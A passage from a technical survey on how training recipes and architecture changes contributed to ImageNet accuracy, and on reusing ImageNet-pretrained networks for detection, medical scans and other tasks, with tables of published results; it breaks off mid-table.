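With the new training recipe, ResNet-50 is more accurate than ResNet-152 was with the old one. The lead of ResNeXt-50 over ResNet-50 shrinks from 1.5 points to 0.1, and the squeeze-and-excitation version falls slightly behind. Some of the advantage of these later designs may therefore have depended on the older recipes. But the team tuned the new recipe for ResNet-50, which probably gave that network an advantage.

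The training recipe can even determine which architecture scores higher. Wightman and colleagues compared ResNet-50 with DeiT-S, a vision transformer of about the same size, and developed a separate recipe for each, both with 300 passes through the training data. ResNet-50 won with its own recipe, 79.9% to 79.6%, and DeiT-S won with its own, 80.4% to 79.2%. So training two networks in the same way does not guarantee a fair comparison. Chance also affects the results. When the team trained ResNet-50 a hundred times with different random seeds, its accuracy ranged from 79.50% to 79.98%, a wider range than its 0.3-point lead over DeiT-S.

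In *Revisiting ResNets*, training changes alone raised the top-1 accuracy of a larger network, ResNet-200, from 79.0% to 82.2%. Squeeze-and-excitation modules and a few small changes to how the network downsamples its feature maps then raised it to 83.4%, so training accounts for about three quarters of the improvement. For ResNet-50, extra regularization raised accuracy from 79.7% to 82.7%. The ResNet-50 scores were measured on images held out from the training set, so they are not comparable with the usual validation scores.

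The order of the steps also matters. Going from 90 passes to 350 lowered ResNet-200's accuracy by 0.5 points because the network overfitted. Longer training became useful only with more regularization. When the Google team added dropout, accuracy fell by 0.3 points, and when they weakened the weight decay in the next step, it rose by 1.5. The weight decay had been too strong in combination with the other methods, so neither figure is a good measure of one method's effect by itself.

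An earlier paper, *Bag of Tricks for Image Classification with Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), had raised ResNet-50's accuracy from 75.3% to 79.29%. It changed both the training method and some details of the architecture, so the gain can't be attributed to training alone.

### From ResNet-50 to ConvNeXt

*A ConvNet for the 2020s* reports the opposite experiment, in which the recipe stays fixed and the architecture changes. The team from Facebook and Berkeley first retrained ResNet-50 using a recipe similar to those for vision transformers, with 300 passes over the images. Then, without adding attention, they changed the network one step at a time to resemble Swin-T, a small vision transformer. Each accuracy is an average of three runs, except in the first row.

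| Step | Top-1 accuracy | Change | Multiplications (billions) |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, standard recipe | 76.13% | | 4.1 |
| New training recipe | 78.82% | +2.69 | 4.1 |
| More blocks on the 14 × 14 grid | 79.36% | +0.54 | 4.5 |
| First layer cuts the image into 4 × 4 patches | 79.51% | +0.15 | 4.4 |
| Each 3 × 3 filter covers only one channel | 78.28% | −1.23 | 2.4 |
| Wider layers (from 64 to 96 channels at the start) | 80.50% | +2.22 | 5.3 |
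| Blocks widen in the middle instead of narrowing | 80.64% | +0.14 | 4.6 |
| Single-channel filters move to the start of the block | 79.92% | −0.72 | 4.1 |
| These filters grow from 3 × 3 to 7 × 7 | 80.57% | +0.65 | 4.2 |
| A smoother function (GELU) replaces the ReLU | 80.62% | +0.05 | 4.2 |
| One GELU per block | 81.27% | +0.65 | 4.2 |
| Fewer normalization layers | 81.41% | +0.14 | 4.2 |
| Layer normalization replaces batch normalization | 81.47% | +0.06 | 4.5 |
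| Separate layers shrink the grid | 81.97% | +0.50 | 4.5 |

The result, ConvNeXt-T, is more accurate than Swin-T, which scores 81.3%, with the same computation. None of its parts was new, and most steps made little difference. The largest design gain came from widening the layers, which more than doubled the computation. The previous step had reduced computation by using single-channel filters, which left room for the extra channels. Together, the two steps added one point of accuracy and about a fifth more multiplications.

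The step to 7 by 7 filters reverses one of VGG's main choices. VGG used stacks of 3 by 3 filters because large filters that cover every channel take a lot of computation. A filter that covers only one channel takes so little computation that going from 3 by 3 to 7 by 7 increased the network's total by just 2%. Filters larger than 7 by 7 brought no further gain.

Of the 5.8-point improvement, the recipe contributed 2.7 points and the design changes 3.2, with 10% more computation. In a larger version that started from ResNet-200, the recipe added 2.9 points and the design 2.5. These nearly even splits probably understate the recipe's share. The ConvNeXt team used settings that suited transformers, while Wightman and colleagues got an average of 79.7% from ResNet-50 with the same number of passes through the training data. From that baseline, the design changes added about 2.3 points. This comparison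 is not exact either, because a recipe tuned for ConvNeXt might also raise its score.

### Gains that depend on scale

In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) question whether any single number can describe the gain from better methods. They removed newer components from small language models one at a time and measured how much more compute the models then needed. Most components reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. The separate reductions multiply to a factor of 21.7, but the components together achieved only a factor of 7.9 because their effects overlap.

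The gain from changing the architecture grew with scale. A transformer needed 7.9 times less compute than an LSTM, the older recurrent design, to reach an easy target and 29 times less to reach a harder one. Gundlach and colleagues extrapolated this trend to the language models of 2023. They attributed 88% of the total gain, measured in logarithms, to the switch to transformers and a better division of compute between model size and data, both of which bring larger benefits as compute grows. If they are right, the measured rate of progress depends on the starting point, because a series of ever larger transformers that improves every year relative to an LSTM may not improve at all relative to an ordinary transformer.

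The estimate extrapolates from models of at most 29 million parameters to models that used many thousands of times more compute. A revised version also lowered the estimated total gain from 6,930 times, the figure quoted in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), to 3,360 times. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) accepts the main finding but suggests that researchers may have developed methods for large models because compute was growing. With a fixed compute budget, they might have found more methods that help small models. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, a co-author of an earlier language-model estimate concedes that such estimates are very uncertain and that better training data may explain much of the gain.

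None of these studies recalculates the ImageNet shares, and *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* still uses the nine-month estimate. But the formula behind that estimate assumes that a year of better methods is worth the same multiple of compute for every network, which Gundlach and colleagues reject. Some evidence suggests this assumption is wrong for images too. Vision transformers overtook ResNets only when trained on many more images. Erdil and Besiroglu themselves cite an experiment by Karpathy, who replaced a 1989 digit-reading network with a tiny vision transformer that used the same compute. The transformer did badly, even though other modern techniques more than halved the old network's error.

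### What remains of the case for architecture

The evidence for architecture is strongest for the years up to 2015. At 34 layers, adding residual connections reduced top-1 error by 3.5 points with the same training method and practically the same computation. More compute was not enough without a better design, since VGG-16 was less accurate than ResNet-50 despite using about four times as many multiplications per image.

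Better training also did not close AlexNet's gap with ResNet-50 in the one test that kept AlexNet's architecture fixed. *Label Refinery* (2018) trained AlexNet on the predictions of an earlier copy of itself instead of the original labels. Three rounds raised its top-1 accuracy from 57.9% to 61.2%, while a ResNet-50 trained on the original labels reached 75.7%. A full modern training recipe might have helped AlexNet more, but it would have to add another 14.5 points to match a ResNet-50 trained without one.

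The claim that architecture drove progress is much weaker for the years after 2015. Retraining ResNet-50 with newer methods adds 4.3 points. Under the older training recipes, replacing it with ResNet-152 added only 2.2 points, and switching to ResNeXt-50 added only 1.5. In the ConvNeXt experiment, several years of design ideas together added 3.2 points to the smaller network and 2.5 to the larger one, about as much as the new training recipe did. A paper that compares a new network with ResNet-50's old score of 76.1% can therefore report a gain of four points even if the new design is no better.

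The gains probably can't be divided exactly between architecture, compute and training methods, because each affects how much the others help. Stochastic depth only works in a network with connections around its blocks, batch normalization allows much higher learning rates, and residual connections let researchers use extra compute for more layers.

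## Reusing ImageNet-trained networks for other tasks on photographs

Many researchers wanted to use networks trained on ImageNet for tasks other than sorting photographs into its 1,000 classes. Suppose a botanist has 2,040 labelled photographs of 102 kinds of flowers, far too few to train AlexNet's 61 million weights from scratch. A network that has learned to recognize dogs, trucks and mushrooms already responds to edges, textures and shapes, which flowers also have. In *What makes ImageNet good for transfer learning?*, Huh, Agrawal and Efros (2016) described starting from an ImageNet network as the de facto standard for a wide range of vision problems.

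### Frozen features and fine-tuning

The first step is to remove the network's last layer, because its 1,000 outputs stand for classes that the new task does not have. The rest, called the backbone, turns a photograph into a list of features. In AlexNet this list has 4,096 numbers, so a new last layer for 20 classes needs only 4,096 × 20 + 20 = 81,940 weights, just over 0.1% of the original total.

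The simplest option is to freeze the backbone, run every training image through it once, and train a linear classifier on the stored features. Fine-tuning trains the whole network by gradient descent, starting from the ImageNet weights in every layer except the new one, which starts from random weights. Researchers usually lower the learning rate so that fine-tuning does not erase what the network has already learned.

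Yosinski, Clune and colleagues (2014), in *How transferable are features in deep neural networks?*, give a rule of thumb for choosing between freezing the borrowed weights and fine-tuning them. When the dataset is small and the network is large, fine-tuning may overfit, so freezing is safer. With more data, fine-tuning usually improves the result. With a very large dataset, there is little need for borrowed weights.

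Detection and segmentation need more than a new last layer, so researchers attach further layers to the backbone's feature maps and train those as well.

### Early results with frozen features

In *DeCAF*, Donahue, Jia and colleagues (2013) trained their own copy of AlexNet, froze it and fitted linear classifiers to its features. On Caltech 101, with 30 training images per class, they reached 86.9% accuracy, compared with 84.3% for the best earlier method, which combined five kinds of hand-designed features. With one training image per class, they still reached 33.0%. On SUN-397, a collection of 397 kinds of scene such as abbeys and diners, they reached 40.9%, compared with 38.0% for the best earlier method.

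These gains are modest, and on Caltech 101 the older methods had no outside images to learn from, as Donahue and colleagues acknowledge. The difference was much larger in a test with office objects, where the team trained a classifier on product pictures from Amazon's website and tested it on webcam pictures of the same kinds of objects. The classifier got 11% right with SURF, a hand-designed descriptor, and 52% with the network's features. The team also released its code and weights. The network could process about 40 images a second on an eight-core computer, so laboratories could try it without a graphics card.

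A few months later, *CNN Features off-the-shelf* (Razavian, Azizpour and colleagues, 2014) reported similar tests with OverFeat, a public network much like AlexNet. The table compares its features with the best earlier method that did not use a convolutional network. The last column shows results after the team added cropped and rotated copies of the training images and rescaled the features. Scores are mean average precision for PASCAL VOC and percentage accuracy for the others.

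| Dataset | Best earlier method | Network features | Network features with added copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| PASCAL VOC 2007, 20 kinds of object | 71.1 | 73.9 | 77.2 |
| MIT-67, indoor scenes | 64.0 | 58.4 | 69.0 |
| Caltech-UCSD Birds, 200 species | 56.8 | 53.3 | 61.8 |
| Oxford Flowers, 102 kinds | 80.7 | 74.7 | 86.8 |

Without the added copies, the network's features did worse than the specialized systems on three of the four datasets, so the often repeated claim that they beat those systems depended partly on these extra steps. But some of the older systems had more information. The best one for birds used the marked positions of body parts, and the best one for flowers first separated each flower from its background.

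### Object detection with R-CNN

At the 2012 contest's workshop, researchers argued about how far AlexNet's result would carry over to object detection on PASCAL VOC, where progress had been slow since 2010. Girshick, Donahue and colleagues (2013), in *Rich feature hierarchies for accurate object detection and semantic segmentation*, settled the matter with a system called R-CNN. It processes an image in four steps:

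1. An existing algorithm, selective search, proposes about 2,000 regions that might contain an object.
2. The program stretches or squeezes each region to 227 by 227 pixels.
3. AlexNet turns each region into 4,096 features.
4. A linear SVM for each class scores every region, and the program drops regions that overlap too much with a higher-scoring one.

Girshick et al. first trained AlexNet on ImageNet classification because they considered PASCAL VOC too small to train it. They then replaced the 1,000-way layer with a 21-way one, for the 20 VOC classes and the background, and continued training on the proposed regions at a tenth of the original learning rate. Most regions show only background, so each batch combined 32 object regions with 96 background ones, which gave objects a larger share than random sampling would.

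Detection is also scored by mean average precision (mAP), but an answer counts as correct only if its box overlaps a true one sufficiently. On VOC 2010, R-CNN scored 53.7, or 50.2 without a final step that adjusts the boxes. An earlier system that classified regions using visual words from hand-designed descriptors scored 35.1. Both systems started from the same region proposals, so most of the gap must come from the features and their training.

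Results on VOC 2007, without the box adjustment, separate the contributions of ImageNet and of fine-tuning:

| Layer that supplies the features | ImageNet weights only | After fine-tuning |
|---|---|---|
| Last pooling layer | 44.2 | 47.3 |
| First fully connected layer | 46.2 | 53.1 |
| Second fully connected layer | 44.7 | 54.2 |

A popular detector that used only hand-designed features scored 33.7, more than ten points below the network that had never trained on a VOC image. Fine-tuning helped the fully connected layers far more than the pooling layer. Girshick and colleagues infer that the convolutional features are general, and that fine-tuning mostly trains the later layers to combine them for the new classes.

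They also replaced AlexNet with the public VGG-16 weights. With adjusted boxes, the score rose from 58.5 to 66.0, but each pass through the network took about seven times as long. Researchers who had built a detector around one contest network could improve it by downloading a better network.

### Which layers carry over

Yosinski and colleagues measured how general each layer of AlexNet is. They split the 1,000 ImageNet classes at random into halves A and B, with about 645,000 images each, and trained a network on each half. Then they copied the first n layers of network A into a new network, froze them, and trained the remaining layers from random weights on half B. If the new network did worse than one trained entirely on B, the copied layers were presumably too specific to A. As a control, they repeated the procedure with layers copied from network B.

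The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Accuracy fell from the third layer on, but in the middle of the network it also fell for the control, whose layers came from the target task, so features specific to A cannot explain that drop. It probably occurred because neighbouring layers adapt to one another during training, and new upper layers cannot relearn how to work with the lower ones while those stay fixed. Features specific to A caused most of the loss only in the sixth and seventh layers.

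A random split of the ImageNet classes puts some cats and dogs in both halves. Separating man-made things from natural ones instead increased the drop in accuracy at the last copied layer from 8% to 25%. Copied layers still did better than random ones. With three or more layers of random filters, accuracy was close to chance, though better settings might have improved some of those networks.

Fine-tuning the copied layers removed the losses and made the networks about 1.6 points more accurate than networks trained only on B, or 2.1 points if at least five layers came from A. Longer training doesn't explain the gain, because control networks trained just as long on B alone barely improved. Pre-training can help even when the new task has more than half a million images, at least when the two tasks are as similar as two random halves of ImageNet.

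### How many images and classes pre-training needs

Huh and colleagues pre-trained AlexNet on reduced versions of ImageNet-1k and fine-tuned each network on other tasks. For one version, they kept all the images but used WordNet to merge the 1,000 classes into 127 broad ones. For another, they removed every class that also occurs in PASCAL VOC.

| Pre-training | VOC 2007 detection (mAP) |
|---|---|
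| None | 41.3 |
| All images, 1,000 classes | 58.3 |
| All images, 127 broad classes | 55.5 |
| 771 classes, none of them in VOC | 57.8 |
| 1,000 classes, 500 images each | 57.0 |
| Places, a collection of scene photographs | 53.8 |

Training on the broad classes preserved 14.2 of the 17 points that pre-training added, so learning to tell 120 dog breeds apart contributed little to detection. The pre-training images also did not need to include the target objects.

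Pre-training on 500 images per class lowered transfer performance by only 1.3 points. ImageNet accuracy is far more sensitive to the amount of data. In a separate test with a shorter training schedule, Yosinski and colleagues found that AlexNet's top-1 accuracy fell from 55.2% with all the images to 47.6% with 500 per class and 38.4% with 250. With 100 per class, the network did not learn at all.

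For a fixed number of images, Huh and colleagues found a slight advantage in having fewer classes with more images each. The difference was clearest on VOC detection with 250,000 training images, where the network trained on fewer classes scored 54.8 and the one trained on 1,000 classes of 250 images scored 52.5. But elsewhere in the paper the second network's score is 54.6, so even this difference may not be real.

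All of these experiments used AlexNet, and Huh and colleagues suspected that deeper networks could make use of more data. For detection, however, the gains from a larger ImageNet seem to be small. *ImageNet-21K Pretraining for the Masses* (2021) reports a COCO score of 44.3 after pre-training on ImageNet-21k, compared with 42.9 after ImageNet-1k.

### ImageNet accuracy as a guide to transfer

Researchers who chose VGG or ResNet over AlexNet as a backbone assumed that a better ImageNet classifier would also do better elsewhere. Kornblith, Shlens and Le at Google tested this in *Do Better ImageNet Models Transfer Better?* with 16 networks, whose top-1 accuracy ranged from 71.6% to 80.8%, and 12 datasets of photographs, including food, cars, pets and textures. They retrained all the networks with the same settings. To compare easy datasets with hard ones, they converted each accuracy p to log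 odds:

log(p / (1 − p))

On this scale, going from 98% to 99% accuracy counts for far more than going from 50% to 51%, because it halves the errors. The correlation between ImageNet accuracy and average accuracy on the new datasets was 0.99 with frozen features and 0.96 with fine-tuning, where 1 would be a perfect straight line.

With weights published by various teams, though, the correlation for frozen features was low and not statistically significant. ResNets did better than networks with higher ImageNet scores. The Google team traced the difference to four choices made in training the Inception networks: label smoothing, dropout, an auxiliary classifier, and batch normalization without the scale parameter γ. These changed ImageNet accuracy by less than one point, mostly for the better. But together they lowered accuracy on the new datasets by about as much as the gap between the best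 and worst of the 16 networks.

With fine-tuning, the four choices had only a minor effect, presumably because further training can repair the features. Newer ResNet-50 recipes often include label smoothing and other strong regularization, so their higher ImageNet scores may not mean better frozen features.

The same experiments show where ImageNet weights add little accuracy. Fine-tuning beat training from random weights in 189 of 192 combinations of network and dataset, but sometimes only slightly. On a dataset of 196 car models, the best network reached 93.3% with fine-tuning and 92.7% from random weights. On 100 types of aircraft, it reached 89.0% and 88.8%. ImageNet has more car pictures than the car dataset but sorts them into only ten classes, so classifying them requires little of the detail that distinguishes one model from another. Across all the datasets, fine-tuning still came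 close to its best accuracy in about a seventeenth of the steps needed when starting from random weights.

A good architecture helps even without its ImageNet weights. When networks were trained from scratch on the larger datasets, the correlation between their accuracy there and on ImageNet was still 0.86. On datasets with fewer than 10,000 images, the correlation was only 0.29, too weak to rule out chance.

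### Detectors without pre-training

Pre-training may not be necessary if training on the new task is long enough. *Analyzing the Performance of Multilayer Neural Networks for Object Recognition* (2014) contains an early hint of this. An R-CNN trained from scratch on the 13,000 labeled objects of VOC 2007 scored 40.7. With another 25,000 objects it scored 52.3, close to the 54.1 of a pre-trained network that used only the first 13,000.

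In *Rethinking ImageNet Pre-training*, He, Girshick and Dollár (2018) made the full case for training detectors from random initialization, using Mask R-CNN, a successor of R-CNN, on COCO. They trained for longer and changed the normalization. Detectors work on large images, so only a few fit into each batch, which makes batch normalization unreliable. Pre-trained detectors avoid this by keeping the averages from ImageNet. A randomly initialized detector has no such averages, so they used forms of normalization that do not depend on a small batch. The scores below are for a ResNet-50 backbone. COCO scores are lower than VOC scores because COCO's measure averages over several overlap thresholds, some of them strict.

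| Training steps on COCO | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 180,000 | 36.8 | 40.3 |
| 270,000 | 39.5 | 40.8 |
| 360,000 | 40.6 | 40.9 |
| 450,000 | 40.7 | 40.9 |
| 540,000 | 41.3 | 41.1 |

Stopping after 180,000 steps, a normal length for fine-tuning, would have suggested that pre-training raised the score by 3.5 points. The longer schedule is also fairer than it looks, because the two networks process almost the same number of pixels in total, roughly 9.5 trillion with pre-training and 9.1 trillion in the longest run from scratch. The pre-trained network processes many more images, about 131 million compared with 8.5 million, counting repeats, but COCO's images are much larger.

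With a strict overlap threshold, the network trained from random initialization scored about a point higher than the pre-trained one. This may be because ImageNet classification rewards a network for naming an object but not for locating it precisely. A much larger network also did slightly better without pre-training, scoring 50.9 against 50.3 with it.

This stopped working when training images became scarce. For the smaller subsets, He and colleagues tuned the settings for the pre-trained network and used the same ones for the random start:

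| COCO training images | Random start | ImageNet start |
|---|---|---|
| 35,000 | 36.3 | 36.3 |
| 10,000 | 25.9 | 26.0 |
| 3,500 | 9.3 | 16.0 |
| 1,000 | 3.5 | 9.9 |

Separate tuning raised the last random-start result only to 5.4, so the limit for COCO is between 3,500 and 10,000 images. On PASCAL VOC, however, the random start reached only 77.6 with 15,000 training images, against 82.7 for the pre-trained network. The number of objects may matter more than the number of images. COCO has about seven objects per image and VOC has 2.3, so the VOC training set contains about 35,000 objects. The COCO limit corresponds to between 25,000 and 70,000 objects, so the two results are consistent.

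Many practical projects have fewer labelled objects than that, and the pre-trained weights are free, so He and colleagues still considered ImageNet pre-training useful. But their result is evidence against the idea that a detector can learn something from ImageNet that it could never learn from enough detection data.

### General backbones in 2025

Researchers still pre-train networks, but often use other sources of information in place of ImageNet's labels. In one approach, an image network and a text network learn to produce similar vectors for a photograph and its caption, and dissimilar vectors for a photograph and another photograph's caption. The pair can then classify photographs without labelled examples by comparing each photograph with the names of the classes. *SigLIP 2* (Tschannen, Gritsenko and colleagues, 2025) describes a Google model of this kind that is also trained to write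 captions and fill in hidden parts of images.

The other approach is self-supervised learning, which Siméoni, Vo and colleagues at Meta used in *DINOv3* (2025) to train a vision transformer with seven billion parameters without captions or labels. They then froze it and trained a single linear layer to label every pixel (segmentation) or estimate its distance from the camera (depth). In the table, a higher segmentation score (mean intersection over union) is better, as is a lower depth error.

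| Backbone | Pre-training | Segmentation, ADE20K | Segmentation, VOC 2012 | Depth error, NYUv2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | Images only | 55.9 | 86.6 | 0.309 |
| DINOv2 | Images only | 49.5 | 83.1 | 0.372 |
| Web-DINO | Images only | 42.7 | 76.1 | 0.466 |
| SigLIP 2 | Images and captions | 42.7 | 72.7 | 0.494 |
| Perception Encoder | Images and captions | 38.9 | 69.2 | 0.590 |

Siméoni and colleagues, who built DINOv3, ran this comparison, and their network is larger than most of the others. Size alone does not explain its lead, because Web-DINO also has seven billion parameters. DINOv3 outperforms caption-trained networks only on tasks that depend on location. Siméoni and colleagues describe it as comparable to them on tasks that concern the whole image, such as classification.

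The comparison includes no network trained only on ImageNet labels, so DINOv3's lead over the older backbones is hard to state exactly. A linear layer on frozen DINOv3 features reaches about 88% top-1 accuracy on ImageNet-1k, against 80.4% for ResNet-50 and 82.0% for ResNet-152 when both are trained with the best recipe of Wightman and colleagues. In segmentation, the fine-tuned VGG-16 of Shelhamer and colleagues scored 56.0 on an earlier edition of VOC, 30 points below DINOv3. In detection, a system built on frozen DINOv3 features scores 66.1 on COCO, against 50.3 for the large pre-trained Mask R-CNN of 2018. The newer systems also have far more parameters, more training images and better detection or segmentation methods, so these gaps do not measure the effect of training without labels.

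ImageNet accuracy is also a less reliable guide to how the newest backbones perform on other tasks than it was for the 16 networks of 2018. During long training runs, DINOv3's classification improved while its features for individual patches got worse. The team countered this by penalizing the network when the similarities between pairs of patches in an image departed from those in an earlier version. In one test, this raised the segmentation score on ADE20K from 50.3 to 55.7 while ImageNet accuracy fell from 88.2% to 88.0%, so a team choosing by ImageNet accuracy would have picked the version that was worse at segmentation.

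Few users can run a network with seven billion parameters on every photograph, so Meta also trained smaller networks to imitate it. They include vision transformers with 21 million to about 800 million parameters, and versions of the convolutional ConvNeXt. Meta still used ImageNet, mixing the ImageNet-1k photographs into DINOv3's much larger training collection.

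## Reuse in medicine, science, industry and language

Other fields borrowed both the trained weights of the ImageNet networks and their designs. The weights encode what a network learned from photographs, so they may help less when the new images look different. A team can also take only the design and train it from random weights on any kind of data.

### Medical scans

By 2019 most medical imaging teams started from ImageNet weights, although chest X-rays look little like the photographs in ImageNet. In *Transfusion*, Raghu, Kleinberg and colleagues (2019) tested this practice on about 250,000 photographs of the retina, which doctors use to diagnose diabetic eye disease, and on 223,000 chest X-rays. They trained each network both from ImageNet weights and from random weights. They compared the results by the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a network scores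 a randomly chosen image with the disease above a randomly chosen image without it. Guessing would give an AUC of 50%.

On the retina photographs, ResNet-50 reached 96.7% with ImageNet weights and 96.4% without. On the X-rays, ImageNet weights raised ResNet-50's score for two of five conditions and lowered it for three, always by less than the spread between runs. A network with 1.1 million parameters, a twentieth as many as ResNet-50, reached 95.8% on the retina photographs, although its top-5 accuracy on ImageNet was only 73.5%, against 92% for ResNet-50. Raghu and colleagues point out that these diagnoses depend on small local details, such as red dots on the retina, whereas an ImageNet picture usually has one clear subject.

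ImageNet weights did make training faster. To find out why, the team initialized each layer with random weights that had the same mean and variance as the trained network's weights in that layer. These random weights kept the scale of the trained ones but none of the learned features, and they still sped up training considerably. Copying only the first layer's trained weights also helped a lot, and edge filters generated from a formula worked just as well in that layer.

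The team then trained ResNet-50 on smaller sets of retina photographs:

| Training images | Random weights | Random weights at ImageNet scale | ImageNet weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 92.2% | Not reported | 94.6% |
| 10,000 | 93.3% | 94.4% | 94.8% |
| 50,000 | 95.3% | 95.5% | 95.7% |
| 100,000 | 95.9% | 95.8% | 96.0% |

With 10,000 images, starting with weights of the right scale accounted for 1.1 of the 1.5 points gained. Raghu and colleagues attribute the gap at 5,000 images to ResNet-50's size, because a network about a third as large gained only 0.3 points from ImageNet weights. But that smaller network reached only 93.9%, so a hospital with 5,000 images would still have done best with a pre-trained ResNet-50.

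In *What Makes Transfer Learning Work For Medical Images*, Matsoukas, Fredin Haslum and colleagues (2022) replied that "Transfusion" had examined a special case, large datasets that look unlike ImageNet. They compared five medical datasets and used the Fréchet inception distance (FID) to measure how far each was from ImageNet. FID compares the features that an Inception network computes for two collections of images, and a higher value means the images are less similar. The table shows results for ResNet-50 and for DeiT-S, a small vision transformer. Scores are AUC, except that the retina photographs are scored by agreement with doctors' grades and the skin pictures by recall, so scores are comparable only within a row.

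| Dataset | Images | FID | ResNet-50, random | ResNet-50, ImageNet | DeiT-S, random | DeiT-S, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retina photographs | 3,662 | 160 | 0.845 | 0.888 | 0.684 | 0.894 |
| Mammograms | 10,239 | 155 | 0.919 | 0.957 | 0.907 | 0.949 |
| Skin lesions | About 25,000 | 141 | 0.664 | 0.795 | 0.576 | 0.824 |
| Chest X-rays | 224,316 | 181 | 0.796 | 0.800 | 0.740 | 0.792 |
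| Lymph node tissue | 327,680 | 202 | 0.948 | 0.960 | 0.921 | 0.962 |

ImageNet pretraining clearly improved ResNet-50's results on the three smaller datasets but helped little on the two large ones. On the lymph node images, copying only the scale of the pretrained weights gave a score of 0.959, nearly the full benefit of pretraining. The transformer improved on all five datasets. Copying the scale alone gave it almost no benefit on the large datasets, so its improvement there must have come from the pretrained features. Matsoukas and colleagues suggest that even the largest public medical datasets are too small for a transformer to learn features as good as those it learns from ImageNet.

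The two largest datasets are also the least like ImageNet, so this comparison can't fully separate size from similarity. The retina experiment in "Transfusion" isolates size because it changed only the number of images, and the gain there fell from 2.4 points to 0.1.

The length of training matters too. Krones (2026), in *From pre-training to downstream performance*, trained ResNet-50 on 75,312 chest X-rays and found that starting from ImageNet weights raised its average AUC from 75.1% to 80.3%, a much larger gain than Raghu and colleagues had found. But Krones stopped after 30 passes over the data, while the X-ray schedule in "Transfusion" still lowered the learning rate at pass 90. Much of the five-point gain may therefore come from faster learning, as it did for object detectors on COCO.

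Krones also pre-trained a small vision transformer on 100,000 unlabelled medical images. Pre-training on chest X-rays from a different source gave 79.7% after fine-tuning, compared with 77.8% for ImageNet weights. Retina scans gave 77.4% and chest CT scans only 75.7%, so using images of the same part of the body was not enough to beat ImageNet. Pre-training on the same X-rays with labels gave 72.3%, which suggests that the method mattered as much as the images.

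Weights trained on medical images can perform worse than ImageNet weights. *Patient-Level, Leakage-Aware Deep Learning for Cross-Center Periapical Radiograph Classification* (2026), a paper on dental X-rays, notes that earlier studies disagreed about RadImageNet, a large radiology collection. *ProtoCAM* (2026) reports that a ResNet-50 with ImageNet weights beat one with RadImageNet weights at classifying breast ultrasound images from few examples, reaching a macro F1 score of 91.0%. F1 combines the share of a class's cases that a program finds with the share of its answers for that class that are right, and macro F1 averages this over the classes. One suggested reason for the result is that RadImageNet mostly shows sharp boundaries between bone and tissue, while ultrasound is grainy and low in contrast.

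In another ultrasound task, *USB Gym* (2026) found no detectable benefit from ImageNet weights. For one ResNet-50 design, the final position error changed by 0.04 mm, with an interval from 1.50 mm better to 1.42 mm worse. That interval is too wide to show that the weights made no difference.

### More accurate ImageNet networks on practical tasks

A team using ImageNet weights still has to choose a network. Kornblith and colleagues had found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy nearly always performed better on other photographs from the web. In *Does progress on ImageNet transfer to real-world datasets?* (2023), Fang, Kornblith and Schmidt repeated the test on six datasets collected for practical purposes. They fine-tuned 19 networks, from AlexNet to ConvNeXt, and tuned the training settings for each. The slope in the table is the gain on the new task, on a scale of 0 to 100, for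 each extra point of ImageNet accuracy among networks that score above 70% on ImageNet.

| Dataset | Task | Training images | Slope | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Caltech Camera Traps | 15 kinds of animal | 14,071 | 0.11 | 0.17 |
| APTOS 2019 | Five grades of diabetic eye disease | 2,930 | 0.01 | 0.06 |
| Human Protein Atlas | 28 protein labels in microscope images | 22,582 | 0.29 | 0.26 |
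| SIIM-ISIC | Melanoma or not | 46,372 | 0.05 | 0.44 |
| Cassava | Healthy leaves and four diseases | 17,118 | 0.02 | 0.12 |
| EuroSAT | Ten kinds of land in satellite images | 21,600 | 0.00 | 0.05 |

At a slope of 0.05, a network that is ten points better on ImageNet gains half a point on the new task. Even the two steeper slopes are uncertain. With all 19 networks, a correlation would have to exceed about 0.46 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. These correlations exclude the networks below 70%, which raises the threshold further, and none of the six reaches 0.46. If the weaker networks are included, the trend is clearly upward, so moving from AlexNet to VGG did help on these tasks.

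The reasons for the flat slopes differ between datasets. On EuroSAT there was almost nothing left to gain, since every network above 60% on ImageNet scored over 98.5%. The eye disease task still had room for improvement. Stronger colour changes and geometric distortions in training raised agreement with the doctors' grades by 0.03, on a scale where 1 is perfect. Combined with larger images and extra data, they brought ResNet-50 to 0.896 and ResNet-152 to only 0.890, while the winner of the original competition had 0.936.

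On the melanoma images, networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did no better by AUC, though the trend was stronger by plain accuracy. The winner of the cassava competition got 89.5% from EfficientNet-B4 and 89.4% from MobileNet, a much smaller network designed for phones. The trend was steepest for the protein images, which look nothing like photographs. It was less steep for the camera-trap images, although they have more in common with ImageNet, which includes many animals. Fang and colleagues suggest that larger networks help on tasks with a lot of room for improvement.

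They also looked for other explanations of the difference from the earlier study. Their set-up reproduced the strong correlation on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, so a small number of classes is probably not the cause. The training sets were similar in size in both studies, and parameter counts did not predict the results. All 12 earlier datasets came from the web and are closer to ImageNet, as measured by FID, than the six practical ones. The source of the images is therefore the most likely cause, though six datasets is a small sample.

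### Wildlife, factories and microscopes

Several studies from 2026 compared ImageNet weights with newer or more specialized ones. In *Camera trap classification with deep learning under ground truth uncertainty*, Hockerts, Stewart and colleagues (2026) trained ResNet-50 to recognize 17 kinds of animal in pictures from automatic cameras in Kenya, with 700 images of each. Starting from ImageNet weights gave better results than starting from weights trained on similar pictures from the Serengeti. Training on ImageNet first and the Serengeti second was no more accurate than ImageNet alone, but it needed the fewest passes over the Kenyan images.

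The Serengeti pictures were much closer to the task, but the team used only 11,200 of them, 700 for each of 16 species. ImageNet-1k has 114 times as many images. The result suggests that a large, varied collection is better than a small one that resembles the task, but it doesn't show how well the Serengeti project's full archive would work.

The result was the opposite with more images from the same source. In *Self-supervised learning for zebrafish embryo phenotype evaluation*, Lautenschlager, Hayot and colleagues (2026) sorted 135,484 microscope images of embryos into ten classes, mostly developmental defects. They pre-trained ResNet-50 with SwAV, a method that learns to assign two distorted copies of an image to the same group. The table gives accuracy with a linear classifier on frozen features and after fine-tuning with labels for about 168 embryos.

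| Pre-training | Frozen features, all labels | Fine-tuning, 5% of labels |
|---|---|---|
| None | Not tested | 45.7% |
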